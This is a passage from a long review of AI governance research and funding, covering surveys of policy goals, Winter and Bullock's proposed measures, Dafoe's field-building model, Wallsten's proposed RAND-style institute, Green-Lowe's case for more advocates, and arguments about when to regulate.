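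Clarity about a goal doesn't require consensus, and Muehlhauser said that Open Philanthropy could spend heavily on a goal that many experts rejected if the case convinced it. But he took the disagreement as a sign that the underlying questions were hard. Another possible explanation is that people judge a study by whether they like its conclusion. Muehlhauser touched on this in a July 2021 reply to a reader, writing that a fair amount of unpublished work on goals existed but had usually failed to convince anyone who wasn't already sympathetic to its conclusions. The forecasting tournament on existential risk later produced a similar result. If that explanation is right, better studies will help less than the arithmetic suggests.

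He advised building skills and credibility for a possible "crunch time", when people would make the most important decisions about AI. He guessed that this period, if it came before 2100, would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. For those who wanted to do the research anyway, he recommended first getting experience in a government or a leading AI company, or taking a narrow question from somebody who already had that experience.

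### Asking the field, and mapping it

The Rethink Priorities survey of late 2022, commissioned by Open Philanthropy, was an attempt to get past this bottleneck. It asked its 107 respondents about the 53 intermediate goals and invited them to suggest others. It also asked how large they thought the risk was, when they expected transformative AI, and what their "theory of victory" was, meaning the main plan by which humanity could plausibly get through the development of transformative AI with good long-term results.

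The results are in a linked folder, and Rethink Priorities asks everyone who opens it to follow a policy on sharing them. People originally had to request access, but by July 2023 anyone with the link could read the folder, though the policy still applied. The change was partly because the team had revised its view of the risks and benefits. The main fully public result is therefore that, even before ChatGPT, there were more than fifty distinct goals for specialists to judge. One reader said the list had made him appreciate how much there was to work on. Restricted results can still guide funders, but they do less to create agreement among people who haven't seen them.

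Suppose respondents to such a survey score two goals from −2 to +2, and both average zero. Everyone scores the first goal 0, but half score the second −2 and half score it +2. The first goal is probably a waste of money, whereas the second could be very valuable or very harmful and is an excellent subject for research. The spread of scores is therefore a better guide than the average to uncertainty about whether a goal would help or harm, though neither shows which respondents are right.

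The survey soon became dated. A member of the Rethink Priorities team later said that ChatGPT and other events had changed what work was needed and opened several policy windows (short periods when politically impossible measures become possible), so new readers might notice odd omissions from the survey.

In *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* (2022), Maas asked which sets of assumptions lead people to favour different goals. He listed fifteen perspectives, the last of which is a placeholder for any he had missed. People with the "partisan" perspective want to pick one competitor in the AI race and help it win safely, while "coalitional" people want a joint programme so that there is no race. "Anticipatory" people would pass rules now for future transformative AI, and "adaptation-enabling" people would mainly keep today's institutions flexible. "Containing" people want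 to delay the technology or never build it, and "exploratory" people think nobody knows enough yet to act safely.

Maas's list helps to explain why it is so hard to resolve whether an action helps or harms. Briefing legislators about human-level AI is a natural step for someone with the anticipatory perspective, but some people who prefer to set good precedents with today's AI, or to build a network of future advisers, would avoid the subject. Backing one national champion could undo the work of someone trying to arrange a joint programme. Whether a single action helps or harms can therefore depend on which overall plan is correct and on what everyone else is doing.

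One reader objected that he identified with ten of the perspectives and that people should do more or less all of them. Maas agreed that a mixture was sensible under present uncertainty, and he tentatively chose a portfolio that favoured learning, flexibility and network-building. He would switch to anticipatory rules and urgent engineering if AI was coming extremely soon and the technical safety problem looked solvable, and to containing AI if the safety problem looked nearly hopeless. A rule like this is more useful than a vote on the best perspective because it specifies the evidence that should change the plan. The series stopped after its second post, but Maas's review of the field's literature followed in 2023.

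### Goals that seem good in every scenario

Perhaps researchers can avoid the problem by choosing goals that help whichever perspective is right. A reader of *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* who had worked with governments on long-term decisions said he had found such goals fairly easily. He wanted the people with power over AI to be well equipped to make good decisions when they had to, and he derived specific policies from that goal, such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy software. He was surprised that the field had published so few lists of goals, scenario exercises or other standard planning work.

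Muehlhauser replied that there was no consensus even on making government smarter about AI, though in some cases the critics only doubted that the goal would be important or decisive and didn't think it harmful. In the table, this much milder objection moves probability from "benefit" to "no effect" without adding any to "harm". The reader then refined his own goal, writing that smart officials may do no good unless they also have good incentives and room to act.

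Winter and Bullock build a whole strategy on goals of this kind. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and to spend almost without limit on becoming able to regulate well later. Their list includes:

- confidential reports from AI developers to a federal agency;
- protection for employees who report serious dangers, even where nobody has broken a law;
- more government testing of models, and support for independent testers;
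- better security against theft at AI companies;
- much better pay and faster hiring for technical experts in government.

The burden of reporting can be small. One estimate is that a rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

Winter and Bullock argue that even if there is a 95% chance that the money for a measure is wasted, a 5% chance of some good would justify spending it, given the stakes. This argument works only when harm is very unlikely. A measure with a 5% chance of 100 units of benefit and a 6% chance of 100 units of harm has a negative expected value, and raising the stakes makes it more negative. Winter and Bullock accept that governments should be wary of counterproductive measures, so their argument depends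 mostly on whether the measures they list are as harmless as they seem.

Some critics of the list fear that a regulator with new powers and staff will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock call this concern legitimate and answer that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They also concede that whistleblower rules could help employees take trade secrets and that reporting duties could become burdensome, but they think good drafting can prevent most of this. Other critics think that adopting only mild measures is harmful. *Against AI Half Measures*, by two American law professors, argues that lawmakers who go straight to half-hearted guardrails never ask whether some AI systems should exist at all.

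Both objections are about what happens after a measure passes, so they are hard to test in advance. The worry about power-hungry regulators seems weakest for testing and hiring, which give officials knowledge but no new authority over companies. The worry about half measures is more serious when a weak law uses up the political attention that a stronger one would have needed. A reporting rule might instead help stronger rules pass by giving their supporters evidence. So the goals on the list are probably safer than most, though calling them "good in every scenario" overstates how safe they are.

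### Waiting can also do good or harm

The technology keeps developing while researchers study whether a goal helps or harms, so doing nothing in the meantime is not neutral. For example, the grant with a 30% chance of harm is worth 10 units today and 40 after a perfect study. If the study takes so long that the possible benefit shrinks from 100 units to 25, the grant will be worth only 0.4 × 25 = 10 units by then, and the funder will have gained nothing from the study.

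Whether waiting helps depends mostly on how long the work takes to produce results and how easily people could undo it. Winter and Bullock think it would be a mistake to wait before hiring experts. Recruitment and secure channels for sharing information take years to set up, so a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late. If the experts prove unnecessary, the government can let them go.

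They reach the opposite conclusion about a federal law that would stop states from regulating AI. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so it would be unlikely to reverse a mistake, and they would therefore wait until it is clear which state laws are causing trouble.

Existing institutions can also weaken while people deliberate. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, gave $100,000 to a British think tank for polling and communications in defence of the UK's AI safety institutions. It argued that rebuilding them later would cost far more than defending them now. That reasoning applies only if the institutions do good, but someone who thinks they probably do has a reason to defend them before being sure.

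### Why people backed specific measures from 2023

In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, Muehlhauser listed twelve policies that he tentatively favoured for the United States. He quoted his earlier statement that it was difficult to know which goals would help, and wrote that much had changed since then.

In several of the twelve, he wanted the government to track advanced chips, require security features on them, license large clusters and be able to shut those clusters down quickly. He suggested licences, export controls, tests and protection against theft for the most capable models. The rest included incident reporting, clearer liability, public money for safety and security research, and an exemption from competition law so that companies could cooperate on safety.

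He warned that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny and that any of them might turn out to do more harm than good. For example, public funding for safety research could backfire if the government defined the research too loosely and ended up advancing AI's capabilities faster than its safety. He was on Anthropic's board, unpaid and without shares, when he proposed rules that would bind the company and its competitors.

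But after the recent advances in AI, many people had started asking him for policies, and he had seen how suddenly politics could shift. He also thought ambitious regulation was justified when half of the experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome from the technology. Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy* shows how quickly Washington moved over the following year: a senator's principles for regulation in June 2023, a long executive order in October, nine Senate forums on AI by the end of the year, and a framework for extreme risks from Senator Mitt Romney and colleagues in April 2024. Politicians were going to choose something, so an adviser who stayed silent until the signs were clear would have left the choice to others.

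More specific proposals are also easier to judge. "Tighter regulation" covers so many possible laws that no one can say whether it would help. If the proposal is a rule that developers must report serious incidents, researchers can ask who would read the reports and what the agency could do with them. Muehlhauser also reduced the risk of harm by leaving out the subsidies he had come to doubt and by preferring measures that would let a government slow AI during the most dangerous period over measures that only slow it now.

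Others supported similar policies. GovAI's *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 submission to the White House science office, recommended compulsory reports on training runs above a certain size. It also recommended that companies that rent out computing power check the identity of their largest customers. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues reported that the 51 experts who answered the 2023 survey on company practices overwhelmingly supported steps such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and letting outsiders audit them.

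Later, writing on a forum as lukeprog, Muehlhauser named a different main obstacle, a lack of political will. He listed the government AI safety institutes, the draft European code of practice, companies' own safety policies and the chip export controls as arguable examples of concrete progress. He had left the export controls off his 2023 list because he saw both advantages and drawbacks, so he seems to have grown more favourable to them.

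### What people still disputed in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about how fast AI development should go. Barnett and Scher favour an eventual halt to dangerous AI development, while Winter and Bullock think a treaty against frontier AI would be bad policy and, for now, politically hopeless. They worry about authoritarian states, and they also argue that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. A halt joined by every major country and verifiable by inspectors would address the worry about authoritarian states, but not the argument about lost benefits. Research on verification could therefore change some opponents' minds, while others would need evidence of how much AI is likely to reduce other dangers.

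State laws are a second ongoing dispute. A bill in June 2025 included a provision to stop American states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Supporters of the provision feared that companies would face conflicting state rules. Winter and Bullock accept that Congress will eventually need to override some state laws, but they object to doing so before a federal law can replace them. Whether a ban like this helps or harms depends heavily on whether Congress would then pass such a law, and its recent record makes that doubtful.

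Events can make a policy goal that once looked safe look harmful, as happened with emergency powers. According to Winter and Bullock, writers on AI governance concentrated on these powers for years because a government might have to act within days against an AI system that had escaped control or was helping terrorists. Then, in a dispute with Anthropic over a contract negotiation with the US Department of War, the government took or threatened steps such as shutting the company out of defence supply chains and forcing it to modify a model. Winter and Bullock think the government was apparently abusing its powers to punish lawful positions, but they note that an executive might need to take the same steps in a real emergency. They left wider emergency powers off their list. A researcher who still wants them must work out how to write a power that a government can use within days against a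 dangerous model but not against a company that has only refused its terms.

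## How the research is organised and paid for

Drafting an emergency power like that would take a lawyer, someone who understands AI models, and an employer willing to pay both before any legislator has asked for the draft. The right employer depends partly on what the work is meant to produce.

### Written answers or people to call

In 2020 Dafoe, who then led GovAI, described two ways of valuing research. One is the "product model", in which funders pay for written answers to particular questions. This suits a problem like finding a COVID-19 vaccine, where everyone could say beforehand what success would look like. He thought researchers help keep this model popular because a concrete story about results helps them win grants and their careers depend on publications.

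In the "field-building model", the researchers matter more than their reports. By working on a question, they learn the subject, earn a reputation, get to know officials and train younger colleagues. They are then ready to advise when, years later, a general, chief executive or head of state has to make a decision about AI. Dafoe guessed that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from these benefits, and the rest from written answers.

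Dafoe's main example is the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee an arms race and the need for global control. But in 1945 and 1946 the outcome depended on details nobody could have planned for, such as espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe and the rules of the new United Nations. The most serious plan was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, which proposed an international authority to run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. According to Dafoe, it needed the technical brilliance of Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, nearly stopped it, and Bernard Baruch then distorted it and argued for it badly. Dafoe predicts that any blueprint for international control of AI written many years ahead will almost certainly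 fail too, though people learn a lot by trying to write one.

The example shows that expertise has to be available at the right moment, but it gives little support to the 80% figure. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report was itself a written answer. The United States also had the experts, and the plan still failed. It lacked a good advocate, and the Soviet government might not have accepted any version of it.

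### Testing the 80% figure

Dafoe gave no calculation for his guess, and since he ran a centre that trained researchers, he had reason to rate training highly. Someone could check the guess by asking the officials who drafted twenty government decisions about AI what they had relied on, then counting how often they named a document and how often they named a person they had phoned.

Soskis's history of the Nunn-Lugar programme is a study of roughly this kind, and it suggests that credit is difficult to divide. Ashton Carter might never have got to brief the senators without his report, and the report might have gone unread without him. If losing either would have destroyed most of the value, most of the credit could be assigned to each, and the shares would add up to more than 100%. A figure like 80% makes sense only where funders can fund one without the other.

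A fellowship with more good applicants than places could get clearer evidence of its effect by choosing among the borderline applicants by lottery and, five years later, comparing how many winners and losers were advising governments or companies. This would show whether the training helps people become advisers, but not how useful their advice is.

The two models often favour the same grants. Even for field-building, Dafoe advises choosing projects largely for the quality of the research, because good research is how people learn and earn respect. The models disagree about projects that end without a useful paper. Such a project is a failure on the product model, but it may have been a success on the field-building model. A funder can claim that success for a long time, because the decision that would prove it always lies in the future.

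Whom to train depends on how one expects AI to develop. If a single developer may soon build a superintelligent system, Dafoe thinks it makes sense to focus on the groups most likely to build it. If AI spreads through the economy as electricity did, the field also needs people who understand nuclear deterrence, competition law and labour markets. Dafoe gives weight to both possibilities and wants the field to be a "metropolis" with many links to other disciplines, which is one reason to have researchers in several kinds of institution.

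### Where researchers work

A researcher's employer affects what she can publish, what information she can access, and whether her job will exist in five years. No common type of employer does well on all three.

| Employer | Independence | Access to company data | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| University centre | Free of companies and ministers, but the university controls hiring and fundraising | Little | Depends on the host department |
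| Independent institute | Depends on its donors | By invitation | Depends on its grants |
| Government body | Ministers set its mission | Some, often by agreement with developers | An election can change it |
| Company team | Low | The best | Depends on the company's priorities |

*Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) compares many of these institutions. Wallsten, who heads the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, describes Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as arguably the most influential AI governance research group in the world. In 2018 the institute won a grant of up to £13.3 million. The philosophy faculty, which housed it, froze its fundraising in 2020 and declined to renew staff contracts in 2023, and the university closed it in April 2024. The institute blamed administrative friction, while some accounts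 also mention controversies about its director. Wallsten attributes the closure to rules made for managing lecturers and degrees, which didn't suit a centre with outside money and a bigger public profile than its own department. If Dafoe is right about the 80%, the closure destroyed less than it might seem, because the staff could take their knowledge and contacts elsewhere, and the main loss was a place to train their successors.

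Government bodies can lose their purpose even faster. The US AI Safety Institute began in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, with $10 million. Less than two years later, in June 2025, a new administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a new mission. The Commerce Secretary referred to its old mission as "censorship". Wallsten says the government dismantled the institute and turned it from safety to deregulation. This may be too strong, since his own inventory lists the new centre's work as setting standards and identifying risks.

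He thinks something similar happened to the UK's institute, which has a budget of £100 million, when the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The evidence for this is weaker. The new name may signal a narrower scope, but according to the inventory, the institute has also tested at least 16 models before their release and hired from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Few academics could get such access to unreleased models.

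Independent institutes can get it too if a company agrees, as Anthropic did with METR, though the company may then decide what they can publish.

Company teams already have inside access, and they can turn a finding into a rule without waiting for a legislature. But the company can also undo the rule. In February 2026, Anthropic cited competitive pressure when it dropped its promise not to train models above certain levels of capability without proven safeguards. According to Wallsten, it now commits to delaying development only if it is ahead of its competitors and judges the risk of catastrophe to be significant. Inside access doesn't guarantee better analysis, as METR's criticisms of Anthropic's February risk report showed.

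Bodies that companies fund together have a different weakness. The Partnership on AI, which several technology companies founded, maintains a useful database of AI incidents, but Wallsten considers it "a very well-funded conversation" that gravitates towards whatever its members can agree on. Meta better protected the Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, by putting $280 million into an irrevocable trust. But the board mostly rules on individual posts, so its independence covers a rather narrow set of questions.

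### One large funder

In 2015 money was scarcer than people willing to do the work. By 2026 this had reversed, at least for the largest funder, which had too few people to choose grants. In a May 2026 hiring notice, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) expected to direct about $1 billion from its main partner, Good Ventures, to AI grants that year, including technical research as well as policy. It estimated that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire the money would usually go unspent for another year.

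One reader was puzzled because he could name five organisations that could each put another $10 million to good use. A grantmaker replied that some groups wanted a wider range of funders, and that money from elsewhere was scarcer. The grantmaker added that other groups could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet the funder's standard, and that others were waiting because nobody had time to assess them.

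Coefficient Giving also wants to spend less time judging applications and more time deciding what is missing and recruiting founders to provide it. It closed one of its open calls for proposals to make this shift. This should fill gaps faster, but a funder that designs new organisations has much more influence over which questions a field studies than one that chooses among applications.

Wallsten argues that relying on a single source of money is dangerous even when the funder means well. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown received more than $100 million up to 2025, mostly from Open Philanthropy, and would be in trouble if that funder's priorities changed. A subtler worry is that researchers will avoid conclusions the funder dislikes. Berger and Oehlsen answer that they deliberately support people who disagree with them, and gave the top prize in an essay contest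 to a Forecasting Research Institute paper that strongly challenged their thinking about AI risk. This is decent evidence that researchers can doubt the size of the risk and still be funded.

Around the end of 2024, Muehlhauser acknowledged that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. He added that his team recommended groups doing this work to other donors, and that finding promising groups was harder than finding money for them.

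### A RAND for AI

Wallsten wants to build an institution that avoids all these weaknesses. He thinks AI governance has failed more for lack of concepts than for lack of political will. "AI safety" can mean making systems pursue intended goals, testing them for dangerous abilities, engineering them to be reliable, or designing institutions to govern their development. People who use the same words for different problems talk past each other at summits and in legislation.

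The confusion may not explain the failures, though it is real, as Maas's collection of 101 definitions suggests. One of Wallsten's examples is the Paris summit of February 2025, where the United States and the United Kingdom both refused to sign the declaration. The British government said the text did too little on governance and security, and the American government said it went too far towards regulation. Both governments seem to have understood the text well enough and wanted different things.

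Wallsten also identifies gaps that better definitions wouldn't fill. Hardly any studies test whether a measure changed what developers did, methods for verifying an AI treaty are mostly untried, and formal models of competition between developers are supported by little data.

Wallsten's precedent is the RAND Corporation, which became an independent nonprofit in 1948. Over about fifteen years, its researchers and their associates worked out much of the vocabulary of nuclear strategy, including "second-strike capability" (the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack) and "crisis stability" (a situation in which neither side gains by attacking first). He believes the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 rested on this work. He acknowledges that RAND's analysts tended to assume that people behave rationally, which led to disastrous miscalculations in Vietnam, and that RAND had great influence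 with little democratic oversight. Its theories also suited a contest between two superpowers, whereas AI involves dozens of states and thousands of companies. Nobody can know whether the same ideas would have emerged without RAND.

The new institute would have ten senior scholars and four postdoctoral researchers, with 20 to 30 visitors a year. They would work away from Washington and Brussels, choose their own projects, and have editors instead of a communications department. They would study, for example, whether partial verification can support a partial agreement, and when competition between developers makes AI safer. They would also publish an annual assessment of whether companies' safety policies constrain what the companies do. The budget is $11.6 million a year, of which $4.8 million pays for research.

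Wallsten suggests that AI companies pay for most of this through an irrevocable endowment of $250 million that gives donors no board seats or vetoes. Spending $11.6 million a year would use 4.6% of the fund, so with inflation at 2.5% the fund would have to earn about 7% a year to last forever. His model is the Santa Fe Institute, an independent research centre in New Mexico that has lasted forty years. But its founders hoped for an endowment of $300 million, and it now runs on $9 million to $11 million a year with recurring deficits. An irrevocable gift also protects the proposed institute only after the money has arrived, and Wallsten recognises that founders have the most influence at the start, when they settle the board and the mission.

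His most debatable claim is that the institute wouldn't need access to companies' models or training data. He points out that the strategist Thomas Schelling didn't need enriched uranium to develop his theory of deterrence, only broad facts such as how destructive the weapons were and how fast they could arrive. But RAND's analysts worked largely for the US Air Force and could see secret information. The equivalent facts about AI include how fast the leading developers are improving their models and why, which is much of what Anthropic removed from METR's report. Scholars without any access could still study treaties and incentives, but they would struggle to assess whether a safety policy constrained a company because they wouldn't see the company's decisions.

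Wallsten gives his own reasons why the proposal might be wrong:

- Regulation can strengthen the biggest companies by making it harder for others to enter the market.
- It may be impossible to control AI without controlling computing in general. Despite American export controls, at least $1 billion worth of restricted chips have reached China since April 2025.
- Governments may be able to adapt what they already have, such as aviation safety rules or arms control inspections, and need no new theory.
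- Several overlapping institutions may work better than one.
- If nobody can define the problem, there may not be one, or it may be of a kind that people can only handle piecemeal, as they did with the internet.

The points about market power and controlling computing are objections to regulation, and the institute could study them. The suggestion that governments could adapt existing institutions directly challenges the case for the institute. If it is right, the money should go to people who can carry out known designs. Wallsten replies that an unnecessary institute would waste about $12 million a year, while lacking a necessary one could cost far more. $12 million is small next to $1 billion in grants. Suitable people are scarcer than money, because the institute would need fourteen who could do for AI what Schelling did for deterrence, and they would have to give up other work.

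Time may be an even bigger problem. Wallsten would revise or abandon the institute if it hadn't informed any policy decisions after five years, but it would reach full size only in its fourth or fifth year. Most of the famous RAND works he cites appeared between 1959 and 1965, more than a decade after RAND became independent. A fifteen-year programme is a reasonable bet if very capable AI arrives around 2050, but the institute would still be recruiting if it arrived in 2027.

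### Three researchers for every advocate

Jason Green-Lowe makes nearly the opposite diagnosis in *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), a series of seven posts. He ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small group that lobbied the US Congress for strong AI safety laws. He argues that the field already has plenty of good ideas, including a list of proposals nobody has drafted, but far too few people to promote them. He estimates that there are about three researchers for every advocate, and thinks advocates should outnumber researchers.

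He argues that research on AI governance does good mainly by making advocates more effective. A surveyor can be very useful to a thousand carpenters, but a crew of two shouldn't assign one person to surveying full-time. He also ranks work by how many steps it is from a change in the law. Advocates are one step away, people who draft bills two, people who comment on proposals three, and people who study general questions four. Nearly all pre-proposal research falls in the last group.

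His meetings in Washington gave him some reason to think that simple conversations were worth more than new studies. In December 2024, at least five congressional offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. In April 2025, a member of Congress's district director asked him for material explaining what a data centre was.

Green-Lowe calculated his ratio from the public websites of organisations that work on AI governance in the United States, with some help from LinkedIn. He classified people by job title, so a "fellow" or "policy analyst" counted as a researcher and a "communications director" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups. He counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 to 1. He didn't publish the list because some organisations prefer a low profile, but he offered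 to share it privately with people who had a good reason to see it.

The count depends on whom he left out and how he read the titles. The table shows some alternatives. The last is hypothetical, and the others use his own staff numbers.

| Change to the count | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Add CAIP's ten staff, all as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
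| Add the 22 staff of the research group Epoch AI | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| Add 64 researchers at three British organisations | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
| Treat a quarter of the researchers as advocates | 151.9 | 106.4 | 1.4 |

Adding or removing organisations barely affects Green-Lowe's conclusion, but reading the job titles differently could, because many policy analysts brief officials or help to draft bills. He allows for this by assuming that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and do it half as well as advocates, which still leaves almost three researchers per advocate. He has no data on how researchers spend their time.

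Even an accurate ratio of researchers to advocates wouldn't show what the ratio should be. Green-Lowe suggests that the value of the field's work is something like Q × P, where Q is the quality of its ideas and P is the power of its advocacy. If each grows in proportion to the number of people working on it, the product is largest when the two groups are the same size. For a field of about 258 people, that is 129 of each, and the present split gives roughly two thirds of the maximum value. So his formula supports hiring more advocates, but not having more advocates than researchers unless an extra advocate adds proportionally more to P than an extra researcher adds to Q.

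That could well be true. A good paper from 2019 is still available for free, while advocates have to start again with every new Congress. But Q can be negative if a favoured measure does more harm than good, and then stronger advocacy makes things worse.

Green-Lowe and Dafoe both doubt that papers are the main way researchers do good, but they disagree about whether research jobs produce people whom officials consult. Green-Lowe challenges researchers to name the officials they have spoken to this month and say what those officials will now do differently. Answers from a few hundred researchers would be a useful test of the 80% figure.

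### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

CAIP ran out of money in 2025 after about two years. In that time its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff, and offices accepted their edits to three draft bills. They also wrote a model law to license the most capable AI systems. One CAIP staff member later admitted that nobody really knew how much the work had achieved, because most of it was meant to build relationships for later.

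He also said that CAIP had hired too quickly and put people in jobs that didn't suit them. Its leaders disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. People who knew the funders told him that these problems explained much of CAIP's difficulty in raising money, but he thought that funders set too high a bar for advocacy groups in general.

Open Philanthropy told CAIP that it respected the group's policy ideas but doubted its political skill. It also said that several organisations were now doing great work on AI safety advocacy, and that there were too few donors to fund them all. This partly supports Green-Lowe, because Open Philanthropy conceded that money for advocacy was short, but it also implies that CAIP wasn't the best use of that money.

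Green-Lowe blames the funders' backgrounds and methods. By his count, the five main funders' grantmaking teams had about four people with research experience for every expert in political advocacy. They also judged applications informally, without the written scoring systems that many other foundations use, so CAIP never learned what results it was expected to deliver. One grantmaker objected that groups would try to raise their numbers, for example by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings. Green-Lowe replied that a funder can also score the quality of meetings, and can overrule the score. He seems right that a funder should be able to tell an applicant what would count as success. But scoring wouldn't necessarily have saved CAIP, since a grantmaker who doubted its political skill could have scored it low on that.

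American tax law also explains part of the imbalance. Donors can't deduct gifts to organisations set up mainly to lobby, and many foundations can't fund them at all. The former employee guessed that about 2.5% of spending on AI safety goes to direct advocacy, though he thought it could be from 1% to 15%.

Before Green-Lowe's series appeared, Muehlhauser explained that most of his funder's AI money still went to training people and producing basic knowledge because the funder remained so unsure about the risks and how to reduce them. Some of Green-Lowe's readers made a similar point. One agreed that advocacy was needed but doubted that the field had good enough answers yet. Funders also worry that clumsy lobbying could turn AI safety into a partisan issue.

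Both these replies and Green-Lowe's case are more convincing for some problems than for others. Congress already has two bills on DNA screening, so the next salary should probably go to someone who can help get them merged and passed. On AI that speeds up AI research, an advocate who met a senator tomorrow would still need a researcher's help to say exactly what to ask for.

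## How much evidence a proposal needs

Even when an advocate has a specific proposal, a senator can object that it is too soon to legislate. No AI system has caused a catastrophe yet, and a law based on a guess could itself do harm. How much evidence the senator should demand depends on how much harm waiting could do and on what the law would require people to do.

### The case for waiting

Open Philanthropy argued against early regulation in 2015 and 2016, while it was making AI risk one of its priorities, so it wasn't arguing out of complacency. It has since updated its thinking, but the argument is still common.

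Open Philanthropy wrote in 2015 that it was premature to advocate regulation because the risks and the policy options were "poorly understood". This is convincing for rules that depend on the missing knowledge, such as a ban on dangerous models, which a legislator can't sensibly write without knowing which models are dangerous. But she doesn't need to know what dangers engineers will find in order to protect those who report them. The argument also includes no standard for how much understanding is enough, so an opponent of regulation could keep using it indefinitely.

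In a 2016 post for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky wrote that regulating the AI of the time would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive, because it could slow down systems that he thought posed few risks and did significant good, or drive research underground or abroad. Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* describes a related problem with rules for future technologies, which is that companies face the paperwork immediately while the benefits come later.

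Karnofsky was judging the systems of 2016, and his judgement is out of date. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and that Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Whether a rule drives research abroad depends on how hard it is to obey. A company might move a laboratory to escape a ban on training large models, but it is unlikely to do so to avoid emailing the government every few months. Moving doesn't help if the rule covers every model on sale in the country.

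Open Philanthropy also had to explain why funding policy research wouldn't lead to premature regulation. It guessed that careful thought would make rules more likely only where they were needed. If governments regulated AI anyway, which they might, better analysis would improve the result. Karnofsky was also willing to fund institutions that would simply argue against regulation for the foreseeable future.

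This assumes that legislators wait for the research, which Congress didn't do with the smallpox law of 2004. It also assumes that researchers report their findings without exaggeration. Karnofsky worried that people he paid to discuss misuse would try to attract as much attention to it as possible. According to Tech Policy Press, something like this later happened with AI and pathogens. Advocates used the danger to make AI risk tangible, and some decision-makers came away more alarmed than the evidence justified. When studies found that the current risk was limited, the advocates lost credibility, so they had less of it when the more worrying virology results arrived.

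The case for waiting was probably right about most regulation in 2016. It still has some force against bans and licences, but much less against rules that mainly collect information.

### What waiting costs

Waiting for more evidence runs into the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people can steer a technology most easily when they know least about it. By the time the harms are obvious, companies have invested, users have formed habits and other systems depend on the design.

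Bommasani and colleagues use the internet as an example. Its designers wrote the early protocols for a small community whose members trusted each other. In 1976 a computing journal documented 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and suggested ways to improve security. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program intended to count the machines on the network. It compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses he had exposed remained. By 2002 so many companies, governments and users had a stake in the network that the chance to secure its foundations had passed.

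The example shows that warnings can come decades before a design becomes too hard to change, but not that a law passed in 1976 would have worked. The open design also made the internet very useful, and a strict security rule might have made it less so. Wallsten warns that rules made too early can also lock a technology into a bad path, because investment, infrastructure and talent organise around whatever the rules reward.

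Callander (2024), in *Regulating AI*, adds politics to the dilemma. He describes a race between regulators learning about a new industry's harms and the industry gaining political power. Regulators learn mainly by watching people use the technology, so they learn faster as the industry grows. But growth also gives the industry money, employees who vote, and products the public likes, which it can turn into political power. By the time regulators know which rule would be best, the industry may be able to block it or rewrite it in its favour. Callander cites the cryptocurrency industry as a warning, because it became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American election cycle.

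Callander makes the argument in words, but some invented numbers make it clearer. If regulators will know enough to write good rules once the industry earns $500 billion a year, but the industry can block those rules once it earns $300 billion, the regulators lose because the industry reaches $300 billion first. Halving the industry's growth rate delays both points without changing their order, so the regulators still lose. But if companies have to report accidents, and regulators learn twice as much from each dollar of business as a result, they will know enough at $250 billion and win. They also win if the industry's money buys half as much influence, since it then can't block rules until it earns $600 billion.

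Slowing the industry would help if regulators could learn about harms in a laboratory while the industry stayed small. Callander thinks laboratory learning is limited in practice. He also cites his finding with a co-author that regulators struggle to get companies that hope to profit to reveal what they privately know about harms, and struggle more when competition is stronger.

His first remedy is to make it harder to turn market power into political power. A legislature could give authority over AI to an independent agency before the industry is strong, preferably a new one, so that companies can't pick a sympathetic regulator. It could also keep the richest parts of the industry separate from the parts that employ many people and have a popular message. These ideas need more research than a reporting rule does, because a badly designed agency is hard to abolish and the industry may capture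 it.

Callander offers no data on how fast AI companies are gaining influence, and his chapter focuses on the companies, though their growth can also create opponents, such as workers who fear for their jobs. Even so, his argument shows that the case for waiting relies on an unstated assumption that a government will still be free to act once it understands the problem.

### What counts as evidence

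In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most capable AI models, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The same year Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" measures, the evidence for the risks behind them should meet a high standard. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard can make the evidence harder to get.

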